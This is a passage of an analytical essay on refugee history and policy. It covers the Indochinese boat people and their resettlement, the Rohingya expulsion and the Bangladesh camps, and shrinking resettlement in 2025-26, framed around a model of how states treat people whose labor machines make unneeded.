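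Forced labor was a motive in many other systems, and that motive would weaken if machines did the work better. The main alternatives to a camp would remain. Reservations for Native Americans are an early example. Esteban and colleagues suggest in passing that the killing stopped only when the survivors accepted reservations, where they had little claim on the land's wealth, but they did not test this interpretation. In the model, confinement lowers f, the fraction that rulers owe, instead of B, the number of people they owe it to. Rulers who can confine people this way have no financial reason to kill or expel them, and no reason to let them live well.

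## Refugees from Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos: how they were resettled, and why it ended

In 1983 Ghana hesitated to admit even its own citizens when Nigeria expelled them. Around the same time, other countries were admitting hundreds of thousands of people from Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos who had no claim to citizenship there. Step 4 of the hopeful reply, that some other place admits people, has rarely held on such a scale. The reasons these countries admitted refugees, and later stopped, indicate whether countries could do the same for people whose labor nobody wants.

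### Who left

Communist movements won the wars in all three countries in 1975. More than three million people left over the next two decades, according to *Flight from Indochina*, a history by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR). In the last days before Saigon fell, the United States evacuated about 140,000 Vietnamese with close ties to the defeated southern government. Vietnam's new rulers put more than a million of those who stayed into "re-education camps" and sent city dwellers to farm remote "new economic zones". The Hmong, a highland people who had fought on the American side and lost 20,000 soldiers, were the first to flee Laos. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge regime killed more than a million people by execution, hunger, disease and overwork, but only about 34,000 escaped to Thailand while it ruled. Hundreds of thousands more went to the Thai border after Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end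 of 1978 and famine followed.

Vietnam's ethnic Chinese began to leave in large numbers in 1978. Amer (2013), in *Examining the Demographic Changes of the Ethnic Chinese in Vietnam Since 1975*, finds that the causes differed between south and north. In the south, Chinese families owned much of the wholesale trade and about half the retail trade, and in March 1978 the government banned private trade and confiscated shopkeepers' goods. In the north, people fled because they expected a war between Vietnam and China. About 160,000 had crossed into China by July. Many had been fishermen, foresters and industrial workers in one coastal province, and their departure badly disrupted its economy.

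The government's part in the northern exodus is disputed. China called it an expulsion, while some refugees remembered Vietnamese officials assuring them that there would be no war. Katajamäki (2020), in *Voluntary departures, expulsions, or profitable extortion?*, writes that the party leadership had decided in March 1978 to remove the Chinese as a possible fifth column. The pressure was plain by March 1979, when, according to *Refugees from Vietnam*, an official report based on information gathered in Hong Kong, northern officials told Chinese families to leave by mid-April or go to the new economic zones, losing their property either way. Like Idi Amin's government in Uganda, the Vietnamese government drove out people whose work it could have used.

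### Gold for a place on a boat

In the south, the government made money from the departures. Katajamäki reconstructs a program that ran from about August 1978 to July 1979 and was officially open only to ethnic Chinese. Chinese middlemen found a boat, collected gold from the passengers and dealt with the security police, who approved the passenger list, set the departure date and searched people for hidden valuables as they boarded. Adults usually paid 8 to 12 taels of gold (a tael is about 38 grams) and children half as much. Roughly half of the gold went to the state. Some officials also sold places to ethnic Vietnamese at a higher price.

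Gold cost about $250 a tael in late 1978, so an adult paid $2,000 to $3,000. An article in *The New York Review of Books* put the Vietnamese treasury's income from the trade in 1978 at $115 million, or 2.5 percent of national output. That looks too high for the state's share, because at five taels a head it would have taken 92,000 paying adults. Only about 88,000 people reached another country by boat that year, according to the CIA's *Indochinese Refugees* (1983), and they included children and people who had escaped without paying.

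East Germany and Romania charged foreigners for releasing people, while Vietnam charged the emigrants. An exit fee gives rulers some reason to want other countries to accept emigrants, because people won't pay to leave if they have nowhere to go. But Vietnamese officials took the gold before the boat sailed, so they lost no money if it sank. The scheme also relied on families having savings, and people whose work had been worth nothing for years would have little to pay with.

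### Deaths at sea

Nobody knows how many people died on the boats. Amer reports estimates from 10 to 70 percent of those who set out, and prefers 10. Resettlement officers who worked with survivors thought 10 percent was about right. Boats on the northern route to Hong Kong also stayed close to the Chinese coast and avoided pirates. Amer also argues that capsizings cannot have been common, because refugees reacted so strongly to news of them. This argument is weak, because a boat that sank with everyone aboard would have produced no news.

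CIA analysts estimated that 100,000 to 140,000 people had died at sea by 1982. They combined refugees' and fishermen's reports of lost boats with confirmed deaths on boats that arrived, and adjusted for the weather. About half a million people had reached land by then, which implies that roughly one in six to one in five died.

Amer's census figures make the highest estimates of the death rate at sea very unlikely. They imply that about 436,000 ethnic Chinese had left Vietnam by October 1979. If 70 percent of boat people had died, about a million people must have set out by sea, at least 600,000 of them Chinese. Adding the 230,000 Chinese who left overland would bring the total to at least 830,000, nearly twice the number the census implies. The census figures are not enough to tell whether the true death rate was closer to 10 or 20 percent.

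The route to Thailand was the most notorious because of pirates. The 452 boats that arrived there in 1981 carried 15,479 people. Pirates had attacked 349 of those boats, an average of three times each. Survivors reported 578 women raped, 228 abducted and 881 people dead or missing.

Ships could have saved more people if other countries had agreed to take them. A captain who picked up refugees might find no port that would let them ashore. Singapore, for example, demanded a guarantee that another country would resettle them within 90 days. In the first seven months of 1979, when more than 177,000 Vietnamese arrived in the region, ships rescued people from only 47 boats. That August, eight Western governments promised to take anyone rescued by a ship from a country that did not accept refugees. Ships then rescued people from 81 boats in five months, although far fewer boats were at sea.

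### How first asylum broke down

Most boat people landed in Malaysia, Hong Kong, Indonesia or Thailand, which offered at best temporary refuge, known as first asylum. To settle permanently, they needed resettlement, an organized transfer to another country that agreed to admit them. In the first half of 1979, about 34,400 people a month arrived in the region and only 8,900 a month left for resettlement. The countries of first asylum expected to be left with the rest.

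No country in the region had joined the 1951 UN Refugee Convention when the exodus began. Malaysia, which had a history of conflict between Malays and Chinese, feared that a largely Chinese influx would lead to violence. In early 1979 its navy began towing boats back out to sea. In June Thai soldiers forced more than 42,000 Cambodians down a mountainside at Preah Vihear into minefields, where at least several hundred died. UNHCR did not protest publicly because it feared the Thai reaction. At the end of the month, the five members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations declared that they had "reached the limit of their endurance" and would accept no new arrivals.

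### The Geneva bargain of July 1979

On 20 and 21 July 1979, 65 governments met in Geneva. The American vice president, Walter Mondale, urged them not to repeat the failure at Évian. The table sets out the three sides of the bargain they reached. Its main source is the UN secretary-general's report, *Meeting on Refugees and Displaced Persons in South-East Asia* (1979).

| Who | What they offered | What followed |
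|---|---|---|
| Resettlement countries | 260,000 places, up from 125,000 at the end of May, and about $160 million | Offers reached 273,500 for the year to June 1980, and monthly transfers rose to 25,500 by September |
| Neighboring states | Temporary refuge in principle, provided that nobody stayed for good, and sites for processing centers in Indonesia and the Philippines | Most pushbacks stopped |
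| Vietnam | Every effort to stop illegal departures "for a reasonable period of time", and more legal ones | Boat arrivals fell from 57,000 in June to under 9,000 in August, but legal flights had carried only 879 people by the end of September |

Each side's offer depended on the others. Neighboring states would let boats land only if the passengers soon moved on, and resettlement could not realistically have kept up with 57,000 arrivals a month. The United States supplied more than half of the resettlement places. President Jimmy Carter had doubled its intake to 14,000 people a month three weeks before the conference.

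Vietnam kept its promise by force. According to the CIA's *Kampuchea* (1979), it publicized death sentences for people who organized escapes, and guards shot escapers on sight. Some Chinese who had already paid to leave reportedly got their money back. The CIA saw no sign that Vietnam had given up its aim of removing the Chinese. So a government that wanted people gone, and was making money from their departure, closed its border because other countries asked it to. Steps 1 to 3 of the hopeful reply can therefore fail because of step 4, since even rulers with no use for people may hold them in if foreign governments object to receiving them.

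### Where people went and how long they waited

Within eighteen months, more than 450,000 people left the camps for new countries. UNHCR's totals for 1975 to 1995 cover people resettled from camps in the region.

| Destination | Vietnamese | Laotians | Cambodians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424,590 | 248,147 | 150,240 | 822,977 |
| Australia | 110,996 | 10,239 | 16,308 | 137,543 |
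| Canada | 103,053 | 17,274 | 16,818 | 137,145 |
| France | 27,071 | 34,236 | 34,364 | 95,671 |
| All others | 89,132 | 10,960 | 17,755 | 117,847 |
| Total | 754,842 | 320,856 | 235,485 | 1,311,183 |

The United States also admitted more than 500,000 Vietnamese directly from Vietnam by 1999, through the Orderly Departure Program that Vietnam and UNHCR had agreed on in 1979. China settled more than 250,000 people, many of them on state farms.

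Waiting times varied widely. In late 1979 the UN expected to need more than two years to clear the backlog of about 343,000 people, even at 25,000 transfers a month. Cambodians who reached the Thai border after January 1980 had no access to resettlement, and many lived in camps there for over a decade, some of them under shellfire. More than 360,000 Cambodians went home in 1992 and 1993. Hong Kong did not remove its last Vietnamese camp residents until 2000.

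### Why countries accepted them

American and other Western governments had a Cold War interest in people who fled communism. UNHCR reports that some analysts think Washington encouraged departures to show that the southern Vietnamese were "voting with their feet". This would explain why, for more than a decade, any Vietnamese who reached a UNHCR camp counted as a refugee without proving persecution. But resettlement countries became more selective in the early 1980s, and Hong Kong ended automatic refugee status in June 1988, more than a year before the Berlin Wall opened. The Cold War motive therefore helps explain how acceptance began more than when it narrowed.

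A sense of responsibility for the war better fits who was admitted. Americans felt some guilt about Vietnam, and their government gave priority to former employees, prisoners from the re-education camps and the Amerasian children of American soldiers. More than three-quarters of the Laotians, many of them Hmong who had fought for the Americans, went to the United States. France, which had colonized all three countries, was the second-largest destination for both Laotians and Cambodians.

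The two governments' lists for the Orderly Departure Program show the limits of this motive, because the people Vietnam was most eager to see leave were not those the United States most wanted to admit. Vietnam wanted to go on sending ethnic Chinese, and American officials complained that its lists read like the phone book of Cholon, Saigon's Chinese district, as Robinson (2004) recounts in *The Comprehensive Plan of Action for Indochinese Refugees, 1989–1997*. The United States wanted relatives of its citizens and people who had suffered for their ties to it. Because the governments could not agree, the program was in decline for much of 1986 and 1987.

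Private sponsors made it manageable to resettle large numbers of refugees. A dozen mostly religious organizations found housing, schools and jobs for the Vietnamese who reached the United States in 1975. Canada took in 60,000 people in 1979 and 1980, and private groups supported more than half of them. Prominent Americans, including the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin, lobbied for more admissions. The Rustin Center's *Bayard Rustin Urges U.S. Action on Indochinese Refugee Crisis in East Asia* describes his appeal of July 1979. Relatives of families that had settled could also apply to join them.

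Demand for workers was the weakest of these reasons. The United States took in the first refugees in 1975, when unemployment was near 9 percent, and kept admitting them through the deeper recession of the early 1980s. Japan had one of the strongest economies in the world but resettled only 8,803 people in twenty years, fewer than New Zealand. Employment did affect how governments treated refugees after they arrived. In 1982 the US government shortened the period of support for newcomers and pushed them into work, often before they had learned English.

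Gerald Ford and Carter admitted the refugees despite majority opposition. In a 1975 Gallup poll, 54 percent of Americans opposed letting the evacuees settle in the country and 36 percent were in favor. In 1979, 62 percent told CBS News and The New York Times that they disapproved of Carter's decision to double the intake. Roosevelt, facing similar opposition to admitting Jewish refugees, had not tried to raise the quota. Ford and Carter had obligations to allies and wanted to embarrass a communist government, and organized groups were ready to help.

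### How acceptance ended

Governments suspected early on that the promise of resettlement was encouraging people to leave. In 1981 Thailand began putting new Laotian arrivals in a bare camp without access to resettlement, a policy it called "humane deterrence". Arrivals of lowland Laotians fell from 29,000 in 1980 to 3,200 in 1982. In 1987 and 1988 Vietnamese arrivals rose sharply. Many came from northern Vietnam and had no ties to the American side in the war, and few resettlement countries were interested in taking them. By then Western countries faced growing numbers of asylum seekers at their own borders. By May 1989 Malaysia was pushing boats away again.

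In June 1989, 70 governments adopted the Comprehensive Plan of Action. Neighboring states agreed to shelter everyone who arrived until officials had decided whether each person was a refugee. Other countries would resettle those who qualified, along with the 50,670 Vietnamese who had arrived before a cut-off date, 14 March 1989 in most places. Vietnam would take back everyone else, discourage people from leaving secretly and let more leave legally. The International Peace Institute's *Managing the Boat People Crisis* (2016) concludes that a solution became possible only once Vietnam was involved. The United States used the negotiations to get political prisoners released and allowed to emigrate.

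Officials approved about 28 percent of the Vietnamese who applied for refugee status, but the rate was 19 percent in Hong Kong and 53 percent in the Philippines. Some of that gap may reflect the large share of northerners in Hong Kong. The gap between Malaysia and neighboring Indonesia is harder to explain. In early 1992, Malaysia was approving 32 percent at the first interview and Indonesia 3 percent. Nguyen Dinh Thang, who led an advocacy group for boat people, described poor interpreters, corruption and interviews that averaged twenty minutes. Refugees called the process a lottery. UNHCR judged the procedures imperfect but adequate, and used its own authority to recognize about 1,600 people as refugees.

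Rejected applicants at first returned voluntarily, but on 12 December 1989 Hong Kong police put 51 men, women and children on a night flight to Hanoi. Hong Kong had forcibly returned about 2,100 people by the end of 1995, and one official described the flights as a "stick" to make others volunteer. UNHCR counts more than 109,000 returns to Vietnam in all under the plan. Its monitors visited over a quarter of the returnees and found no sign of persecution, though the agency was judging a program it ran.

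The boats had almost stopped by 1992, when 41 Vietnamese sought asylum in the region, compared with about 70,000 in 1989. Fear of forced return was probably not the only cause, since arrivals in Hong Kong collapsed in October 1991, when the United States also announced it was ready to seek normal relations with Vietnam.

Resettlement rose at first. Robinson counts 507,549 people from the three countries who resettled from 1990 to 1995, 15 percent more than in the previous six years. Most of the Vietnamese among them now left legally, including former prisoners, Amerasians and their families. Governments had stopped accepting people simply because they had fled, but still accepted those with a particular claim on the United States. UNHCR describes the plan as a turning point, after which Western countries were no longer willing to resettle refugee populations of this size.

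### Which reasons would remain without a demand for labor

Most of these reasons had little to do with labor, so this is the most encouraging evidence for step 4. Governments admitted well over a million people whose labor they were not seeking, some of them during recessions. If machines did most work, a government could still feel obliged to wartime allies, and families could still ask to bring in their relatives.

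However, these reasons protect only people with the right history. A foreign power would have no comparable obligation to people it had not fought alongside, and such an obligation ends once the people it covers have moved. Family ties last longer and spread, but they help only people who already have a relative abroad. Rivalry between governments could also persist, but it is a reason to admit refugees only when they embarrass an enemy, so it would not help a friendly dictatorship's unneeded citizens.

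Refugees' ability to work also mattered, though the reasons for admitting them don't show it. Church groups and governments expected to support a refugee family for only a limited time. According to a government-commissioned study of 1985, Southeast Asian refugees in the United States were doing about as well economically as other minorities within three years of arriving. If newcomers could never find paid work, their sponsors would have to support them for life. A country made rich by machines could afford that more easily, but most Americans in 1979 opposed admitting more refugees even though the refugees were likely to support themselves before long.

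The countries of first asylum never wanted the refugees' labor and kept most of them in camps. Thailand's leaders said their goal was "not to allow even one displaced person left on her soil". The first-asylum countries let people land while other countries were resettling them. When resettlement places fell behind arrivals in 1979, soldiers and naval crews sent people back toward minefields and the open sea.

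## The Rohingya: expelled from Myanmar and held in camps in Bangladesh

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove out more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State on the country's west coast. Bangladesh admitted them within a few months, without the promises from other countries to take them that Southeast Asian countries had agreed in 1979 to require before letting boat people land. Most of them are still in Bangladesh, in crowded camps where they are not allowed to take ordinary jobs and live mainly on food that foreign governments pay for.

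### Citizenship and movement before 2017

The Rohingya trace their origins to Muslims who settled in the region in the fifteenth century, but Myanmar's governments have long described them as immigrants from Bengal. A 1982 law gave full citizenship to ethnic groups that had settled in the country before 1823, but officials left the Rohingya off their list of 135 such groups. Other residents could apply for a lesser form of citizenship, but few Rohingya had the required family documents. In 2015 the government canceled the temporary identity cards that many Rohingya had used to vote.

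Most Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine, where they needed a permit to spend the night in another village and a separate one to leave their township. Couples needed permission to marry, and local orders limited many of them to two children. Officials profited from the rules by taking bribes for the permits. After violence between Buddhists and Muslims in 2012, the authorities also confined more than 100,000 people, most of them Rohingya, to camps in central Rakhine.

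Step 2 of the hopeful reply does not predict that a government will confine people it has no use for. Myanmar seems to have confined the Rohingya mainly to keep them away from the rest of the country. Leaving Myanmar was illegal but often possible, and officials removed absent people from the household lists, which made it hard for them to return. For years soldiers had made Rohingya villagers carry loads and build roads without pay, so their labor had some value to the army, but this did not protect them.

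The Rohingya who remained in Myanmar after 2017 still could not travel freely. In January 2023 a court in the Irrawaddy delta sentenced 112 Rohingya, twelve of them children, for trying to reach Malaysia without papers. In 2024 the army was losing a civil war in Rakhine and needed soldiers, so it forcibly recruited more than a thousand Rohingya men and boys, whom it still did not recognize as citizens.

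### The expulsion

About 250,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 1978, when the army attacked villages during a citizenship check in the border regions. More campaigns followed in 1992 and 2012, and tens of thousands fled an army operation in late 2016.

On 25 August 2017 the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an insurgent group, attacked security posts and killed twelve people. The security forces responded within hours. They destroyed at least 392 villages, about 40 percent of all settlements in northern Rakhine, and burned most of them in the first three weeks. They killed civilians, raped women and attacked people on the way to the border. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that about 780,000 people reached Bangladesh between August and December.

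The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, accepted an estimate of about 10,000 dead, or roughly one person killed for every 78 who escaped. Myanmar's army killed on a large scale, but most of its victims survived because they could cross a border that Bangladesh had left open.

### Expulsion or genocide

The Gambia, a small West African country, sued Myanmar in the UN's top court in 2019 for breaking the Genocide Convention. In January 2020 the court unanimously ordered interim protection for the Rohingya, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. This was the court's first finding that a state had committed genocide, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court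 says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026).

The judges disagreed about what the army had intended. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group at least in part, and the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) treats that intent as proved only if it is the one reasonable inference from the evidence. The majority drew this inference partly from how systematic the attacks were, the targeting of children, the resettlement of other people on Rohingya land, and years of discriminatory laws and hate speech. The six dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses. But they thought either forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain them, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide based on the judgment and the dissent.

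So the judges agreed on most of what the soldiers had done, but not on whether Myanmar intended to expel the Rohingya or kill them. Esteban and colleagues' model of removal does not distinguish these aims either. Even on the dissenters' view, the terms were far worse than the bearable ones that step 3 requires.

The court did not accept all of The Gambia's allegations. It held that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide, and it did not find it proved that Myanmar had a genocidal policy of preventing births. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment". The ruling cannot be appealed, but the court cannot enforce it. If Myanmar ignores it, the next step would be the UN Security Council, where China and Russia have often shielded Myanmar.

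### Life in the camps

By the end of 2025 the UN and the Bangladeshi authorities had registered 1,143,096 refugees in the 33 camps of Cox's Bazar, a coastal district beside the Myanmar border. The camps cover about 24 square kilometers, so they hold some 48,000 people per square kilometer, more than thirty times Bangladesh's average density. Families live in shelters of bamboo and plastic sheeting that burn easily and slide down the hillsides in the monsoon. On 31 October 2026, another 33,043 refugees were living on Bhasan Char, a silt island in the Bay of Bengal, according to UNHCR's *Bhasan Char Refugee Coordination Group*.

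Bangladesh bars refugees from formal jobs. Fences and checkpoints make it hard to reach informal work outside the camps, and in late 2021 and early 2022 officials demolished thousands of small shops that refugees had opened there. The main legal source of income is part-time "volunteer" work for aid groups, which pay a small daily sum. Humanitarian Action's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025), the UN's funding plan, found that 35 percent of refugee households had no income at all in 2025, up from 27 percent the year before.

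Rohingya children cannot attend Bangladeshi schools. They study in learning centers run by aid groups. Since late 2021 the centers have taught Myanmar's curriculum to prepare the children to return there, but that return has not happened. In 2025, 43 percent of the centers closed for lack of money, leaving more than 190,000 children without education.

Food depends on the same donors. In 2023 the World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, ran short of money and cut the monthly allowance from $12 a person to $8. By that November about 15 percent of young children in the camps were acutely malnourished, the highest rate since 2017. A cyclone had also struck the camps that year, so the cut may not be the only cause. The agency later restored the allowance and paid it in full throughout 2025, though it nearly ran out of money. For 2026 it planned to rank households by need. *Rohingya Camps*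 (Zonaid 2026) describes hunger spreading after the cuts that followed. Save the Children expected 35 percent of the refugees to face "crisis" or "emergency" hunger that year (WebWire, *Bangladesh*).

The camps have grown. Fighting in Rakhine drove about 130,000 more Rohingya into Bangladesh in 2025, according to Humanitarian Action. Violent incidents in the camps became less frequent that year, but gangs and armed groups still robbed people, abducted them for ransom and forced young men to join them. In 2021 gunmen killed Mohib Ullah, the best-known advocate of a negotiated return.

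### The boats to Malaysia

Some refugees pay smugglers to take them by boat to Malaysia or Indonesia. The UN refugee agency counted 569 people dead or missing among the roughly 4,500 who set out in 2023, or about one in eight. That rate is within the range of plausible estimates for the Vietnamese boat people. The agency counted 657 dead or missing in 2024, and in May 2025 it feared that two shipwrecks on successive days had killed 427.

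More than 100,000 Rohingya live in Malaysia. They have no right to work there, but employers hire many of them illegally on building sites and farms. People risk the crossing largely because they can find this work. If machines took over those jobs, Malaysia would still be safer than the camps, but refugees would have no way to earn a living there or repay their smugglers.

### Bangladesh's reasons

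Bangladesh is a poor country, with an average income of about $2,600 a person per year, yet it has borne more of this crisis than any rich country. In the part of Cox's Bazar around the camps, refugees outnumber the roughly 640,000 local people by nearly two to one. Refugees who arrived in 2017 cleared several thousand acres of forest for shelter and firewood, and local day laborers complained that competition from refugees had lowered their wages. The UN plan for 2026 therefore also covers 307,000 Bangladeshis.

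The government spent about $350 million on the housing on Bhasan Char. Critics objected that refugees could not leave the island freely and that cyclones might flood it. In July 2026 the government gave the World Food Programme 400 tonnes of rice for the refugees (BSS, *Govt hands over rice to WFP for Rohingya food assistance*, 2026). That is about a third of a kilogram each, which shows how little the state can contribute to feeding them. *Dwindling Humanitarian Aid Devastates the Rohingyas in the World's Largest Refugee Camp* (Karim, 2026) describes the state's ability to support them as diminishing.

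Bangladesh has never joined the 1951 Refugee Convention and has no refugee law. UNHCR's *Operational Overview* explains that the government manages the camps through directives and letters, so it can change the rules at will. The government officially calls the Rohingya "forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals", a name that implies they will go home. Officials argue in NewsNext's *Myanmar must ensure safe Rohingya return* (2026) that the crisis began in Myanmar and that Myanmar must resolve it.

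Bangladesh has a good argument for refusing to let the refugees settle permanently. If it gave them permanent homes, Myanmar would have expelled a million people without penalty, and it might then expel the several hundred thousand Rohingya who remain. Similar reasoning led the countries of first asylum to insist in 1979 that nobody stay for good. But in nine years the ban on work has not visibly sped up a return. It makes the refugees more expensive to support and leaves them poorer and more exposed to gangs.

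Bangladesh restricts refugees' work partly to protect its own poorest workers. If labor had no market value, refugees could not undercut anyone's wages, and this reason for keeping them apart would disappear. But they would also lose any chance of supporting themselves, and the usual argument for letting refugees settle is that they can.

### An experiment with paid work

Hussam and colleagues studied how having a job affects people in the camps, apart from the money it brings. Only 11 percent of the adults in their study, aged 18 to 45, had worked in the previous month. Participants spent about eight waking hours a day on leisure, much of it napping or sitting idle, and 78 percent met the threshold for depression on a standard questionnaire. Those who had not worked were more often depressed, but this could be because depressed people are less likely to find jobs.

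To separate the effect of working from the effect of being paid, researchers ran an experiment with 745 refugees in three camps between November 2019 and February 2020. They chose five people in each of 149 residential blocks and randomly assigned the blocks to three groups for eight weeks. People in the work group walked around their block four times a day and marked on picture sheets what fifteen neighbors were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. People in the cash group received the same weekly pay for answering a five-minute survey.

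| Group | Blocks | Weekly payment | Change in wellbeing compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | 50 taka ($0.60) | – |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka ($5.30) | +0.06, which could be chance |
| Work | 83 | about 450 taka, for three days' work | +0.21 |

The wellbeing index combines seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations in the work group, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. A year-long counseling program for Rohingya mothers, with 44 weekly sessions, had reduced depression by 0.15 standard deviations. Before the experiment began, people who had lost a friend or relative to the violence in Myanmar scored 0.26 worse than others. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic.

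At the end, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers another week of work. About two-thirds were willing to do it without pay. Roughly half of all the workers preferred the unpaid work to an easier activity that paid 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings.

The cash, 450 taka a week, probably at least doubled what a person could consume. It raised people's satisfaction with life but did little for the other measures. The researchers could not establish why work helped so much more, though workers came to feel more valuable to their families. The job was pleasant, part-time and short, and everyone in the sample wanted work, so harder or longer jobs might do less good. The women who took part were those whose husbands agreed. According to IPA's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*, the benefits were clearest among men.

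The result is partly hopeful for people whose labor has lost its value. The workers benefited from tallying neighbors drinking tea, even though nobody in the market would have paid for the tallies. A country could organize similar work for newcomers whose labor it did not need. But if it only housed and fed them, even generously, many would probably become depressed.

### Attempts at return

Most of the 1978 refugees went back within about a year. Alan Lindquist, who ran the UN refugee agency's local office at the time, reported that some 10,000 had died in the camps by then, most of them children, while officials held back food. A senior Bangladeshi official had told aid agencies that the government would not make the refugees so comfortable that they stayed. About 230,000 of those who fled in the early 1990s also returned, and human rights groups documented beatings and threats used to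 make them go. Myanmar did not restore citizenship to either group, and many of the same families had to flee again in 2017.

Since then hardly anyone has gone back through official channels. In November 2018 and again in August 2019, Bangladesh prepared buses for refugees whom Myanmar had approved, but nobody boarded. The refugees wanted citizenship, safety and their own land first. Myanmar now says it has verified more than 300,000 people for return (CNA, *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation*, 2026), but verification only confirms that someone used to live in Myanmar.

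Myanmar's government no longer controls much of the land the Rohingya came from. The Arakan Army, an ethnic Rakhine force at war with Myanmar's military, captured the last stretch of the border with Bangladesh in December 2024. Rohingya accuse it, too, of killings and forced recruitment. Any large return would need the Arakan Army's consent, and it was not a party to the case before the court.

The court ordered Myanmar to allow a safe and voluntary return, to give back or replace property, and to pay compensation where that is not enough. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done. The day after the ruling, Bangla Mirror's *Dhaka eyes Rohingya repatriation within 18 months* (2026) quoted a Bangladeshi minister who hoped to secure safe passage home within 12 to 18 months. In August Malaysia had announced that Myanmar would take back 5,000 refugees, a plan that The Star's *Malaysia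 and Bangladesh want solutions. Is Myanmar ready for Rohingya return?* (2026) examines. Days after the genocide ruling, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he would go on working with Myanmar on returns, according to Reuters' *Malaysia to continue working with Myanmar on refugee repatriation* (2026).

### Few places elsewhere

Very few Rohingya have left the camps through resettlement. About 900 left Bangladesh for other countries between 2006 and 2010, when the Bangladeshi government stopped the program because it feared that resettlement would attract more refugees. The government let resettlement resume on a small scale in the 2020s, but the United States, one of the main destinations, suspended its refugee program in January 2025. Health workers delivered 12,025 refugee babies in the safe birth facilities of Cox's Bazar in 2025, far more than the number of refugees resettled.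 In Southeast Asia in 1979, by contrast, resettlement transfers reached 25,500 a month.

The reasons that led countries to accept Vietnamese, Laotian and Cambodian refugees mostly do not apply to the Rohingya. No Western army has relied on the Rohingya since the Second World War, when Britain recruited some of them to fight the Japanese. The refugees of 2017 fled a government that few powerful countries wanted to embarrass, and only a few had relatives abroad who could sponsor them.

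### Living on what donors choose to give

In 2026 the UN asked donors for $698.4 million for the refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbors. It had asked for $934 million in 2025, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Naya Diganta. The request fell by a quarter even though the camps had just taken in 130,000 more people. Some of the reduction came from savings, such as shared clinics and cheaper supplies, but the planners also cut services because they did not expect donors to pay for them. The 2026 request comes to about $450 a year, or $1.23 a day, for each person covered, and donors usually give less than the UN asks for. The United States provided about half of the money in 2024, then sharply reduced its foreign aid.

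Step 4 held for the Rohingya in that Bangladesh let them in. But Bangladesh has not accepted them as residents, and no other country has offered to, so step 5 depends on donor governments thousands of miles away. The refugees cannot vote in those countries, and they have no taxes or labor to withhold. They cannot threaten to leave either, because they have nowhere to go legally. In the game between a citizen and a state, E is what the camps provide, and donor legislatures set it each year.

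The Rohingya's only leverage is the trouble they might cause. Humanitarian Action warns donors that funding cuts risk "regional instability" and unsafe onward journeys, which appeals to donors' interest in keeping the refugees where they are. That interest gives donors a reason to pay enough to prevent an exodus, but little reason to pay for schools.

A basic income from one's own government would be safer than the aid these camps depend on, since citizens can defend it in court or by voting. A much richer world could easily afford the camps, but the main donor countries gave less in 2025 than in 2018, when the Rohingya were still in the news, even though the donors had grown richer.

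## Receiving countries in 2025 and 2026, and what happens if they stop needing migrants

Support for refugees other than the Rohingya is shrinking too. Governments offered refugees 195,064 resettlement places worldwide in 2024, 28,924 in 2025 and 20,216 in 2026, according to UNHCR's *Projected Global Resettlement Needs 2027* (2026). Many of the same governments also cut other immigration, even though employers still wanted workers. If machines did most of the work, those employers would have little reason to ask for migrants.

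### Where refugees live and how few places are open

At the end of 2025, 117.8 million people were forcibly displaced, down from 123.2 million a year earlier and the first fall in a decade (UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026)). Most had stayed in their own countries, and 41.6 million were refugees abroad. About 4.4 million refugees went home during the year, many of them under pressure. UNHCR lowered its estimate of how many Afghans need resettlement largely because Iran and Pakistan had sent so many back.

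Two-thirds of refugees live in a country next to their own, and low- and middle-income countries host 68 percent of them. Colombia hosts the most refugees and other people who need protection, 2.8 million, followed by Germany with 2.7 million, according to UNHCR's *With 7 in 10 refugees living in long-term displacement* (2026). Germany is the only rich country of the seven listed here, and the other five are Türkiye with 2.4 million, Uganda with 1.9 million, Iran with 1.7 million, Chad with 1.5 million and Pakistan with 1.3 million.

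UNHCR expects 2.37 million refugees to need resettlement in 2027. The places offered for 2026 would have covered 0.8 percent of the 2026 need. In 2022 governments set a target of 130,000 places for 2027, but UNHCR (2026) thinks they are unlikely to meet it. About 37,000 refugees resettled through UNHCR in 2025, down from more than 116,000 in 2024. Including private sponsorship programs, the 2025 total was 81,800.

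Most of the fall came from the United States. President Joe Biden set a ceiling of 125,000 refugees for each fiscal year from 2022 to 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Refugee Admissions Program in FY2025 and FY2026*. President Trump set it at 7,500 for fiscal 2026. In May 2026 he raised it to 17,500 and gave the extra places to Afrikaners, white South Africans descended mainly from Dutch settlers (AILA, *Presidential Determination Increasing Refugee Admissions for FY26*, 2026). Afrikaners made up about 95 percent of arrivals in fiscal 2026, according to Refugee Council USA (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the policy. The ceiling for fiscal 2027 is also 17,500, with most places for Afrikaners.

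UNHCR has less money too. Its budget fell from $10.6 billion in 2025 to $8.5 billion in 2026 (UNHCR, *Update on budgets and funding (2025 and 2026)* (2026)), and it planned to request $7.14 billion for 2027. Budgets overstate the fall because they show what the agency would like to spend, and donors never fund all of it. Actual contributions in 2025 were $3.6 billion, or about $31 for each displaced person in the world. The United States gave over $800 million of this, but only about $110 million in 2026 (Farge, *UN refugee agency scales back posts and budget for 2027, documents show* (2026)).

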